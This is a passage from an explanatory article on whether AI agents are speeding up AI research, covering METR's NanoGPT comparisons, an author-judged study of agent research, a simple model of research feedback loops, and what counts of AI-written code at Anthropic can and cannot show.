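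This is a much stronger result for AI than METR's, but the tasks differ, so the gap between a 1.5% gain and beating the experts doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. A research task that few people have worked on leaves more room for quick gains than a contest with dozens of contributors. Human performance in *TasteVal* also varied widely. Still, the NanoGPT result doesn't prove that agents can't compete with researchers, because newer models have overtaken the ones it tested. METR wrote that if agents' curves stopped crossing the human ones across all of frontier AI research, that would count as automated research under many definitions, but four tasks cover only a small part of that research.

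#### Asking the original authors

Much research has no score to maximize, so the best available judge may be someone who knows the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. But a count of code or finished experiments would have shown two complete projects. The outcome also fits Anthropic's view that AI has sped up engineering more than judgment.

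### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A one-time gain in researchers' productivity is different from a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. METR has published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether such a loop could sustain itself. A standard equation for research progress, which METR also uses, shows what the answer depends on:

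$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ (a different quantity from the coding share above) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as $A$ rises. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes researchers 20% more productive but makes the next doubling take 30% more effort. Progress then slows, even though AI helps more every year. If the two percentages were swapped, progress would speed up.

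A count of code and an uplift of 2.5 both describe how much AI helps at one moment, so neither can be used to tell which case applies. The NanoGPT records give a little evidence about $\beta$. Contributors needed about as many hours for a 1% gain when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes, so $\beta$ was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Even where $\beta$ is close to zero, a loop would still need agents that keep finding improvements.

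As coding gets faster, other constraints can also start to limit research. Anthropic writes that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. If the computing power for testing those ideas grows more slowly than the number of ideas, faster coding will mostly leave more of them waiting to be tested.

The most important outcome here is how fast the models themselves improve, which the Epoch index and METR's time horizons track. But this can be measured only after a model is finished, and spending on computing power has also been rising, which could also explain faster improvement. By the time these measures show a clear acceleration, a feedback loop will already have started.

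### What the code counts are good for

That delay is a good reason to keep counting code. A company can count merged lines every day at almost no cost, while each of METR's longest runs on NanoGPT took five days and cost up to $10,000. Within months, newer models had overtaken the ones METR tested. Redwood Research, which is sceptical of Anthropic's claims, thinks the share of merged code written by AI has some predictive value and may be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the speedup.

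Both upturns at Anthropic came as its models became able to do more on their own. Random variation or a slow drift in coding style would not produce that timing.

Very large increases in code are also hard to explain away entirely. For a 45-fold rise to reflect only a twofold rise in useful code, about 96% of the code would have to be padding or useless. That could happen if agents are writing thousands of throwaway scripts, but then the way people work at the company has changed completely, and it would be worth finding out who, if anyone, is reading the code. An outsider can't tell from the count whether research has sped up, but a rise that large is a good reason to investigate.

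Anthropic could answer much of that question with data it already has. It could publish the median alongside the average, the share of new code still in use after three months, and how researchers divided their time before and after they had agents. The outside evaluators it plans to bring in could then compare those records with a sample of projects and ask the people running them what they would have finished without agents.
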